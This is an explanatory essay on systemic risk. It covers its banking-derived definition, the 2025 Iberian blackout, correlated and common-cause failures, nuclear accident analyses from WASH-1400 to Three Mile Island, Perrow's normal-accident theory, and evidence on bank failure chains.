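# Systemic risk as the breakdown of a whole system, and what the definition means for assessing threats to humanity

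## What it means for a whole system to break down

Systemic risk is the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to single parts failing while the rest carries on. The widely quoted wording comes from the study of banking, where *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) contrasts "breakdowns in an entire system" with "breakdowns in individual parts or components". Researchers have since applied the idea to electricity, food, trade and the worldwide network of exchange on which most people now depend. Scholars still disagree about what counts as the whole and when it has broken down, and the Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk, anyway* (2009) already found the 2003 wording imprecise, but a few ordinary examples are enough to show the basic contrast.

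A system here is a set of interacting parts that together perform a function. A power grid delivers electricity, a banking sector takes deposits and makes payments and loans, and the world food supply feeds people. A component is a part of a system at whatever level of description an observer chooses. A power station is a component of a grid, but it is also a system whose components include turbines, pumps and a control room.

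Component risk is the risk that one part fails while the system goes on working. One power station shuts down, other stations raise their output, and nobody loses power. A small bank closes and its customers take their accounts elsewhere. A harvest fails in one country and its importers buy from another. These failures can do great harm to the people closest to them, but the system still supplies power, banking or food.

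Much of the definition's meaning depends on the word "interacting". *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes complex systems from merely complicated ones. A jet engine is complicated. Few people understand one, but an engineer can work out its behaviour from the parts and the predictable relations between them. An economy or an ecosystem is complex, because much of its behaviour arises from interactions and studying the parts alone would not reveal it. In a complex system, a small change can have a large effect, and a disruption in one part can spread to others.

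### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025 continental Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, gives the sequence of events. At 12:32:57 generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in the province of Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts more across five provinces one second later. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of the continental grid, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

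Those three losses add up to 2,010 megawatts. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the blackout cut off all demand in both countries, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. So generators supplying about 6 percent of demand dropped out within twenty seconds, and the other 94 percent of demand was cut off too. Engineers needed 12 hours to restore power in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

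The Spanish grid collapsed through a feedback loop. Voltage was climbing fast, and generators have protection equipment that disconnects them when voltage passes a threshold. Many of these generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's flow that does no useful work but raises or lowers voltage. As they disconnected, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Engineers call this a cascade, in which the failure of one part causes the failure of others. Automatic defence plans cut off customers, the standard remedy when a grid has too little generation, but this could not stop a collapse that began with too much voltage.

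The panel's 49 members found no single root cause. The summary issued with the report (ENTSO-E, 2026) lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid cuts in output and uneven stabilising capacity among the factors that combined to cause the breakdown. The rest of the European grid was undisturbed, apart from a very brief effect on a small area of southern France. The event was therefore a total breakdown if the system is the Iberian grid, and the loss of one component if the system is the continental grid.

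### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Disaster specialists use three terms, hazard, vulnerability and exposure, to explain why the same event ruins one place and barely affects another. A hazard is an event or process that could be the immediate cause of harm, such as a river in flood. Vulnerability is the set of properties that determine how much harm the hazard does. For example, a flood that destroys a mud-walled house does much less damage to a concrete one. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach anything vulnerable, so there is none when a flood covers an empty plain. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, attributes disasters to the combination of all three. Its examples of short-sighted decisions are building a chemical plant on a flood plain and a house on the slope of an active volcano. These decisions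 increase the risk even though the river and the volcano are no more dangerous than before.

The UN's official definition of vulnerability, in UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), covers systems as well as individuals, communities and assets. In the Iberian case, the hazard was the fast rise in voltage, and the vulnerability was the state of the Spanish grid, as described in the panel's findings. Spain let its 400-kilovolt lines run as high as 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect. Many renewable plants ran on a fixed setting that did not respond to voltage. Operators manually switched the shunt reactors, which lower voltage, and at 12:32 they had connected only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity.

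Amplification is the process by which a system turns a hazard into harm far larger than its direct impact. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite the container ship *Ever Given*, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade income. They distinguish amplification from vulnerability because a system is vulnerable even before a hazard strikes, while amplification happens only afterwards. Exposure is harder to distinguish from vulnerability at global scale. An earthquake harms people near the fault, so a map will show who is exposed, but a new infection begins in one town and air travel can then expose everybody. Whether the airline network counts as exposure or vulnerability is partly a matter of convention, and Arnscheidt and colleagues treat it as vulnerability.

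### Ten parts and one expected failure

Knowing the parts of a system is not enough to know the whole. For example, if a system has ten parts, each with a 0.1 probability of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is one a year. This is true however the parts influence one another, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent.

Suppose a system has ten parts, each with a 0.1 probability of failing in any given year. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten parts fail in the same year is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, so that either every part fails or none does, that probability is 0.1, which is a billion times higher. The expected number of failures is one a year in both cases.

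A correlation far weaker than perfect has nearly as large an effect. Suppose a storm that knocks out all ten parts strikes once in a hundred years, and in every other year the parts fail independently, at a rate that keeps each part's total yearly chance of failure at 0.1. The storm accounts for only a tenth of any part's failures, so an inspector who examined one part for decades would see almost nothing unusual. Yet the probability that all ten fail together rises from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several parts fail from one shared cause and none brings down the others. In a cascade like the Iberian one, failures are correlated because one part's failure brings down others.

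In every row of the table below, each part fails with probability 0.1 and one failure a year is expected.

| How the ten failures are related | At least one part fails | At least five parts fail | All ten parts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.16% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Shared cause once in 100 years, otherwise independent | 62% | 1.1% | about 1 in 100 |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% | 10% |
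| Exactly one part fails each year, in random turn | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Which column applies depends on how much loss the system can take. If it needs only one working part, it breaks down only when all ten fail, as in the last column, and correlation makes that far more likely. If it needs all ten, the first column applies and correlation helps. The system then breaks down in 65 percent of years if its parts are independent and in 10 percent if they are perfectly correlated. Whether correlation is harmful therefore depends on spare capacity. It harms systems that have spare capacity, as most systems people rely on do, because their builders added it to cope with the loss of a part or two. To work out the risk to the whole system from the risks to its parts, an analyst also needs to know how the failures depend on one another and how many of them the system can absorb.

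Harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) start from the observation that economic disruption tends to rise disproportionately as more banks fail at once. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that two failures together do four times the harm of one. Average yearly harm is then 1.9 units in the independent system and 10 in the perfectly correlated one, although both lose an average of one part a year.

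Measures that make each part safer can make the whole system less safe. Beale and colleagues show this for banks: a bank that spreads its investments lowers its own probability of failure, but when many banks spread theirs in similar ways, the probability that several fail together can increase. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow the example of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them all together makes each ladder much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall. If the rope cuts each ladder's chance of falling in a given year from one in ten to one in a thousand, a safety inspector who looks at the ladders individually would report a hundredfold improvement. Yet without the rope, all hundred ladders would almost never fall in the same year, while with it they would do so once in a thousand years on average.

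Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system collapses. It is easy to confuse with systematic risk, and the journal that published Kaufman and Scott's article on systemic risk printed "What Is Systematic Risk?" across the top of its odd-numbered pages. Systematic risk comes from factors common to the whole economy, such as a recession, so investors cannot remove it by spreading their money over many assets. *A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives* equates it with market risk. A recession may push down nearly every share price on an exchange while the exchange itself keeps trading normally.

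### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Arnscheidt and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic global loss of life and well-being. They offer the death of 10 percent or more of humanity, over 800 million people today, as a rough anchor for "catastrophic". Within this class they distinguish societal collapse from human extinction. Societal collapse is the loss of a society's ability to provide most of its people with the means of subsistence. A sixteen-hour blackout falls far short of this, but a grid failure that lasted until water pumps, food deliveries and fertiliser plants had all stopped would come close. Extinction risk is the risk that no humans survive.

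A worldwide collapse could kill billions of people and still fall far short of extinction, leaving millions alive. Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest that the survivors, in small and scattered groups, might then dwindle below the number a population needs to sustain itself, so a catastrophe could end in extinction without making the Earth uninhabitable. They say that reasoning about a world after collapse is speculative. They also avoid the term "existential risk", which many writers use to cover extinction and similarly grave outcomes, because it requires somebody to judge which outcomes are as bad as extinction.

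Systemic risk and global catastrophic risk are therefore different. A country's banks can all fail without mass death, and a hazard could in theory kill everyone directly, without any system failing first. Arnscheidt and colleagues consider such direct hazards rare, confined to cases such as an exotic physics event that destroyed the planet. In their view, almost every other route to global catastrophe runs through the systems that keep people alive. Much of the death toll from a nuclear war could come from the cooling of the climate and the famine that followed, and the worst effects of climate change would probably come through hunger, conflict and displacement. Some hazards, such as asteroids, come from outside human society, while others, such as nuclear weapons, are endogenous, meaning that the threatened system produces them.

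Governments and researchers mostly organise the study of threats to humanity by hazard. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* describe the threats by their consequences, including the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", but illustrate them with a list of hazards: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and emerging technologies. The resulting report from the research organisation RAND, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, 2024), also examined six threats and hazards, with artificial intelligence in place of emerging technologies.

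A hazard-by-hazard assessment estimates the risk from each hazard separately and then combines the results. An astronomer can estimate how often large asteroids strike without knowing anything about viruses, and different agencies can take charge of different dangers. But Arnscheidt and colleagues object that researchers often study these dangers in isolation although all of them affect one interconnected world, and they propose as a rule of thumb that humanity faces a single global catastrophic risk. If they are right, each estimate could be accurate and the total still wrong, because two hazards can strike together, or one can weaken the systems that would have absorbed the other. The whole-system definition therefore raises the question of when it is still safe to assess threats to humanity one hazard at a time.

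## Accident investigations: failures of parts and failures of systems

In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers faced a smaller version of this question. They had to estimate the risk from machines such as missile launchers and nuclear reactors, and could not wait for disasters to learn how often they would happen. But they knew how often pumps, valves and switches failed, so they worked out how to calculate a whole machine's chance of failing from the failure rates of its parts. Within a few years, they had real accidents to compare with the results.

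### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and traces back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Most junctions in a tree are either AND gates, which join failures that must all happen to cause the outcome, or OR gates, which join failures that can each cause it alone. Suppose two pipes run side by side to a tank, each with a valve. The water stops only if both valves jam shut, so the analyst joins these failures with an AND gate. If both valves are on a single pipe, one after the other, the water stops if either jams shut, so the analyst uses an OR gate.

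To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of independent failures under an AND gate. Under an OR gate, adding them gives a good approximation if the failures are rare.

A real tree may have thousands of branches, so analysts reduce it to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of failures that together cause the top event, but would not cause it if any one of them were removed. For example, a cooling system might have two pumps, A and B, either of which can do the whole job, and one power supply that feeds both. Each pump stops if its motor fails or the power fails. Cooling stops when both pumps stop, which requires the failure of (motor A or power) and (motor B or power). This simplifies to power or (motor A and motor B). The two minimal cut sets are therefore the power failure alone and the two motor failures together, so the analyst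 can see that losing power stops the cooling despite the spare pump.

The simplification also prevents an arithmetical mistake. If each motor fails once in 1,000 demands and the power supply once in 10,000, each pump stops about 11 times in 10,000 demands. Multiplying the figures for the two pumps would give a cooling failure rate of about 1.2 in a million. The minimal cut sets give the correct rate, about 101 in a million, which is more than eighty times higher. Fault trees can therefore handle parts that depend on one another, provided the analyst knows about the dependence and includes it in the tree.

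### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, was the first attempt to do this for the risk of nuclear power as a whole. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took 60 people three years. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melting, so the team had no such accidents to count.

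The team began with event trees, which run in the opposite direction from fault trees. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Along one path the pipe bursts, the emergency cooling fails and the core melts, but the containment building holds. The probability of a path is the probability of the first failure multiplied by that of each later branch, given what has already happened. There were no records of total failure for many of the safety systems, so the team built a fault tree for each one from failure data for pumps, pipes and valves and rates of operator and maintenance error. They then examined 140,000 combinations of possible radioactive releases, weather and population.

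The team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a yearly chance of one in 200 across the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It expected most melts to kill nobody. It estimated a one-in-a-million yearly chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people soon afterwards, the same as its estimate for a meteorite killing that many. The team put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

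All of this depended on Rasmussen's team having found the important accident paths. The team conceded that it could not prove this, but thought it unlikely that it had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the total.

### Common-cause failure and the Browns Ferry fire

Reactor designers rely on redundancy, meaning spare equipment that can take over when the main equipment fails. Consider a plant with two pumps, each of which fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a flooded pump room or a crew reassembling both pumps wrongly. The pumps then fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as before, even though each pump still fails once in 1,000.

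The table shows how often all the pumps fail together if each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the shared cause stops every pump in the plant.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two pumps | Three pumps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 percent | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Adding a third pump appears to give a thousandfold improvement in the first row but almost none in the other two. An engineer who tested only one pump could not tell which row applies, like the inspector who examined only one part of the ten-part system.

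On 22 March 1975 workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole in a wall where they had run new cables. The NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975) describes how they were testing a temporary seal for air leaks with a candle flame. The seal caught fire, and the fire spread from the cable spreading room, which was directly under the control room that two of the reactors shared. The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* puts the start of the fire at about 12:20. Some 20 minutes later the instruments for the emergency cooling systems started to behave oddly. An operator shut the reactor down at 12:51, and three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that powered cooling equipment.

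A reactor still needs cooling water after it shuts down because radioactive decay continues to produce heat. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), the fire disabled every emergency core cooling system on Unit 1 and most of those on Unit 2. The plant had two redundant sets of safety equipment, but a single fire damaged the cables of both. The operators lowered the pressure in the reactor so that a pump meant for other duties could supply it with water.

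According to the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the worst moment came five and a half hours into the fire. By then the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, which they needed to keep the pressure low. Their only remaining source of water was a small pump that normally drives the control rods. It could not have kept up for long, but the operators repaired the valves in time. Lewis and colleagues credit the staff's improvisation with saving the reactor, and they blame part of the danger on builders who had broken the rules for keeping redundant cables apart.

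The NRC tightened those rules in 1980. About two decades later, its inspectors found that many American reactors still did not comply, according to *Fission Stories #98* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. Equipment designed to be redundant may not be redundant once installed. A shared cause can also affect several reactors. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded emergency generators and switchboards at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted within days.

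### The Lewis review

Rasmussen's team published their final report seven months after the Browns Ferry fire, but it did not list fire among the important causes of accidents. Members of Congress had misgivings about the study, particularly its reassuring summary for the public. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included critics of the study, defenders and newcomers.

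Lewis and colleagues thought the logic of fault trees and event trees was sound and wanted the NRC to use them more widely. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated margins of error were far too narrow. They attributed this to thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failure.

Their worst example concerned control rods, which operators insert into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when each fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion demands. If the other two rods also fail in one out of every hundred cases where one fails, all three fail once in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures (the square root of their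 product) and got one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". The one-in-a-trillion figure was absurd, and the team had no good reason to use a geometric mean. An ordinary average of the two figures gives about one in two million, 500 times higher.

The reviewers could also compare the calculations with a real event. During a test at a reactor of American design in Germany, the entire system for inserting the rods failed. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years of Western experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would be out of action on roughly 6 in every 100,000 occasions when operators needed it. Rasmussen's figure had been four to five times lower. One failure is weak evidence, but it was a failure of the whole system, and the rate calculated from it is closer to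 Rasmussen's figure than a factor of 500 would suggest.

Rasmussen's team made a different kind of mistake with Browns Ferry. In an appendix, they put the chance that the fire would lead to a core melt at one in 300. They treated the time at which the last four relief valves failed as random, which implied a 63 percent chance of an earlier failure, when the reactor was hotter. In fact the valves failed because the tank of compressed air they shared ran empty after hours of use. Lewis and colleagues compared the team's reasoning to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank of petrol and giving it a 15 percent chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

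They also held that nobody can complete a fault tree in the mathematical sense, so every total is open to revision. Some omissions made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team had given little credit to operators who improvise, as those at Browns Ferry did.

The NRC accepted the review. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in January 1979 in which the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the public summary and said they did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. They kept the method for comparing accident paths. Engineers continued to disagree about the size of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor* concluded that Rasmussen's average was most likely 12 times too high and his error margins 13 times too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, reports the milder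 view of the electricity industry's research institute that the margins were perhaps understated, but not necessarily greatly.

### Three Mile Island

The next test came ten weeks after Hendrie's letter, on 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Workers had struggled to clear a blocked filter, and at about four in the morning the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor's own cooling water, so that water grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and within seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. So far the valve and the control rods had worked as designed.

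Backup pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because somebody had left two valves closed after maintenance. The operators found and opened them after eight minutes. Meanwhile, the relief valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, when it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Cooling water kept escaping for more than two hours.

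Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water automatically. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it by the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that normally holds a cushion of steam. That level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere and pushing water into the tank. They had been trained not to fill the pressuriser completely, so they cut the emergency flow sharply. The main pumps began to shake as steam passed through them, and the operators switched them off too. Water boiled away from the top of the core. By the time somebody closed a second valve behind the stuck one, the fuel was badly damaged, and about half the core eventually melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity reached the public.

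The accident involved a blocked filter, a misleading light and a stuck valve, each a kind of fault that plants routinely survive. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor, so their responses, though sensible given what they believed, made the accident worse.

The accident both supports Rasmussen's approach and casts doubt on it. His team had concluded that unplanned shutdowns, small coolant leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC was neglecting this finding. Three Mile Island combined all three kinds of event. But at Rasmussen's estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of any melt in the 659 reactor-years the reviewers had counted was about 3 percent, or 15 percent at the pessimistic end of his error margin. One accident cannot settle the true rate, but this one fits the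 reviewers' criticism of that margin better than it fits the margin itself. The nuclear industry itself took up probabilistic risk assessment after the accident, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow went further in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some technologies will produce accidents like Three Mile Island no matter how well people design and run them. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent.

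Perrow distinguished between two kinds of accident, both of which begin with failures of parts. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in a sequence that the designers could have anticipated, as when a wing breaks off an aircraft. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated and that the people in charge cannot understand while it is happening. Perrow also graded harm by how far it reached. As Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) summarise his terms in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, an incident damages only a part or a single unit, while an accident damages more than one unit and disrupts the output of the system. Kaufman and Scott later drew a similar contrast between the breakdown of individual banks and the breakdown of the banking system.

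In Perrow's theory, which he restates in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, system accidents require both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in unfamiliar and hidden ways, often because they share a space, a pipe or a power supply. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly, with little slack for anyone to pause, substitute or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer's illness may upset the timetable in unexpected ways but staff have days to sort it out. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, and everybody can see where it has stopped. Perrow placed nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, aircraft, space missions and military early-warning systems among the systems that have both properties.

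Perrow gave two further reasons for thinking such accidents inevitable. First, complex systems need people on the spot who can investigate and use their judgement, while tightly coupled ones need central control and drilled responses, and he thought one organisation could not do both well. Second, he argued that redundancy, the usual remedy, makes things worse because each added safety device brings new interactions and encourages people to take more risks. Leveson and colleagues accept much of this second point. The managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 relied partly on a spare seal, called an O-ring, in its booster rocket. The first O-ring's failure caused the second to fail, and their confidence in the spare contributed to the decision to launch in the cold.

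Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading case, but it was less of a surprise than he suggested. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos warning of the danger, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. People in the industry had therefore foreseen the interaction, even though the operators had not. Better communication can cure that kind of ignorance without any change in the technology, which matters for Perrow's theory.

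### Replies to Perrow

Researchers on high-reliability organisations, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run hazardous operations for years with very few accidents. They studied US air traffic control and two aircraft carriers, among others, and credited the organisations' safety to technical expertise, constant attention to small problems, a willingness to learn, and authority for those closest to the danger, which lets even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier call off a landing.

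The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons, a case that should have favoured the optimists, because the armed forces handled the weapons under strict discipline and spent heavily on them, and none had ever detonated by accident. He then searched the records for events that the optimists would not expect. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a military base in Minnesota shot at a bear on the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. The resulting alert rang the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there as a backup, so that commanders could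 tell a Soviet attack on the radar from a broken communications link. Had one of its bombs exploded, the radar, the link and the bomber would all have gone silent at once, as they would in an attack. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow.

Leveson and colleagues are not convinced that such a collection can decide the matter, because the same near-misses could be evidence of the Americans' luck or of how well their defences worked. Lewis's group had already supplied a useful test in their discussion of Browns Ferry. A meteorite that lands a hundred yards away is a near miss because chance decided where it fell, but cars that pass within five feet on a two-way street are not, because their drivers are steering. To tell which kind of event Sagan found, we need to know what stopped each one. The officer on the runway looks more like luck than a designed safeguard, which favours Sagan's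 reading of that case at least.

Leveson and colleagues' most damaging objection is that Perrow's categories do not predict accident rates. Perrow puts commercial aviation in his most dangerous group, but it is remarkably safe. He puts manufacturing in the safest group, although it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, where accidents are common. Mining is very dangerous but ranks fairly low on his chart. Perrow acknowledged in a footnote that he might have inferred the complexity and coupling of some industries from how often they had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

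The organisations that the optimists studied do not refute him either, because most of them were not tightly coupled, according to Leveson and colleagues. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Such systems are close to what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, with strong interactions inside each part and weak ones between parts. The aircraft carriers were also at peace, with stable technology and no pressing reason to fly in bad weather. Choosing organisations because they are safe and then listing their practices cannot show that those practices made them safe.

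Perrow and his opponents also assumed that accidents begin when something fails. In 1999 the *Mars Polar Lander* crashed on arrival, probably because its software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as touchdown and shut down the engines. The legs, the sensors and the software all worked as specified. A fault tree containing only component failures would have left out this accident. Leveson and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the whole system and that reliable components do not guarantee it. They also believe that engineers can often lower the risk by removing hazards and loosening the connections between parts, so no industry is inherently bound to have accidents.

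In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are too loosely defined for anyone to tell which ones. Other approaches have largely replaced it in safety science, according to *Normal incidents* (2023), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity that still treats the idea of a normal accident as useful. Perrow's distinction between two kinds of accident has held up better than his claim to know which industries would have the second kind.

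### From single plants to larger systems

Accident cases are strong evidence that unforeseen interactions occur, but poor evidence of how often. One well-documented case is enough to refute the assumption that a system made of safe parts is safe, and Browns Ferry and the *Mars Polar Lander* are both well documented. But investigators write long reports on disasters and rarely write about the many days when a candle near a cable seal did no harm. They also know the outcome when they begin, so they can usually find a chain of causes that makes the disaster look inevitable. Hopkins maintains that few accidents fit Perrow's description. Even if so, those accidents may account for much of the harm, but a collection of cases cannot show whether they do.

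A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Leveson and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons had existed for more than 60 years without an accidental detonation. Even if the chance of one had been 5 percent every year, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of getting through 60 years without one. The record rules out a high yearly risk, but it cannot distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.01 percent.

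Reactors suit this sort of inference because hundreds of similar plants have run for decades, engineers have failure data on thousands of pumps and valves, and the designers' drawings exist. But there is only one worldwide network of trade, food, finance and electricity, it has changed greatly within a lifetime, and nobody designed it. An essay on systemic risk in the magazine Limn objects that the methods developed for nuclear and chemical plants work only for systems with clear boundaries, while infrastructures increasingly depend on one another through shared information networks. A fault tree for the world food supply would need branches for fertiliser, fuel, shipping, credit and electricity, each of which depends on several of the others.

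## Bank failures and the 2003 definition

Nobody designed the banking system or the world food supply, but banking has better records. Thousands of American banks have failed since the 1860s, and economists have used the records to study how often one failure causes another. George Kaufman, an economist at Loyola University Chicago, and Kenneth Scott, a law professor at Stanford, reviewed this research in the article that gave systemic risk its widely quoted definition. They argued that governments exaggerated the danger of one bank bringing down others, and that regulators might have added to systemic risk as much as they had reduced it.

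### The wording and its sources

Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system" and say it "is evidenced by comovements (correlation) among most or all the parts". The comovement they have in mind is a cluster of bank failures in one country or several, or a simultaneous fall in many prices in a securities market.

This second half of the definition describes the evidence for systemic risk without specifying a cause. Failures cluster when one bank brings down the next, but they also cluster when a farm depression ruins a hundred rural banks that have never lent to one another. A cluster of failures therefore does not prove that failure spread from bank to bank. The Atlanta Fed article described the separation of the breakdown from its cause as an advantage of the definition. A 2001 definition from the Group of Ten countries had made the loss of confidence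 part of the risk itself.

The wording of the 2003 definition dates back to at least 1999. Kaufman (1996), in *Bank Failures, Systemic Risk, and Bank Regulation*, still defined systemic risk as a series of losses running along a chain of institutions. A draft by Kaufman (1999), *Banking and Currency Crises and Systemic Risk*, contains the sentence about whole systems and parts almost word for word, with "losses" in brackets after "breakdowns".

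Kaufman and Scott's contrast resembles Perrow's, but the documents do not show that they borrowed it. Their reference list includes economists, lawyers, bank regulators and a few journalists but no accident researchers, and the list in the 1999 draft has none either. Their images of falling dominoes and of roped mountaineers who pull one another off a rock face also come from elsewhere, the second from a governor of the Bank of England. Perrow may have influenced them indirectly, but nothing in either text depends on him. By contrast, *Systems and Systemic Risk in Finance and Economics* (Zigrand 2014) draws explicitly on systems theory, citing Herbert Simon on complex systems and the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby on machines.

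### Three ways for banks to fail together

Kaufman and Scott found that writers used "systemic risk" for three mechanisms. One is a macroshock, a single event large enough to harm most of the economy at once, such as a depression or a collapse in property prices. Borrowers everywhere stop repaying, and the weaker banks fail. Writers who use the term this way usually leave unclear how the event harms each bank.

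Banks can also fail in a chain reaction. Bank A defaults on what it owes Bank B, and B's loss is greater than its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. B then defaults on Bank C. Suppose B has lent A $10 million and has $4 million of capital. If B recovers half the loan, it loses $5 million and fails. If it recovers 70 percent, it loses $3 million and survives, and the chain stops. The chain therefore continues only if, at each link, the loan is large, the loss on it is heavy and the lender has little capital.

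The remaining mechanism, which Kaufman and Scott call common shock or reassessment, does not require loans between banks. One bank fails, for example because its property loans have gone bad, and depositors and lenders wonder which other banks have made similar loans. Finding out takes time, so they first withdraw their money from any bank that might be affected. The banks have to sell assets quickly to repay them, and prices drop below what a patient seller would get, which economists call a fire sale. Sound banks suffer along with unsound ones until investors can tell them apart.

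The first two mechanisms have close equivalents in engineering, since a macroshock is a common-cause failure and a chain reaction is a cascade. Reassessment is harder to match, because a bank can fail when people learn that a similar bank has failed, whereas news of a pump failure does not make a similar pump in another plant stop.

### The evidence on chain reactions

Testing for a chain reaction is mostly arithmetic once an economist knows how much each bank owes the others, but banks rarely publish this. They report their total lending to other banks without naming the borrowers. Furfine (1999), in *Interbank Exposures*, identified individual loans using records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments. If one bank sends another $10 million and receives $10,001,527.78 the next day, the extra $1,527.78 is a day's interest at 5.5 percent, and the payment was an overnight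 loan. Furfine reconstructed such loans among 719 commercial banks in February and March 1998, then calculated what would have happened if the largest borrower had failed.

He first assumed that lenders would lose 40 percent of their money, in line with an earlier estimate of losses at failed banks. Between two and six other banks would then have failed, depending on the day. Together they held at most 0.8 percent of all commercial bank assets, and a second round of failures was rare. At a loss of 5 percent, no other bank would have failed. Even if lenders had lost everything, at most 21 other banks would have failed, holding just under 3.5 percent of assets.

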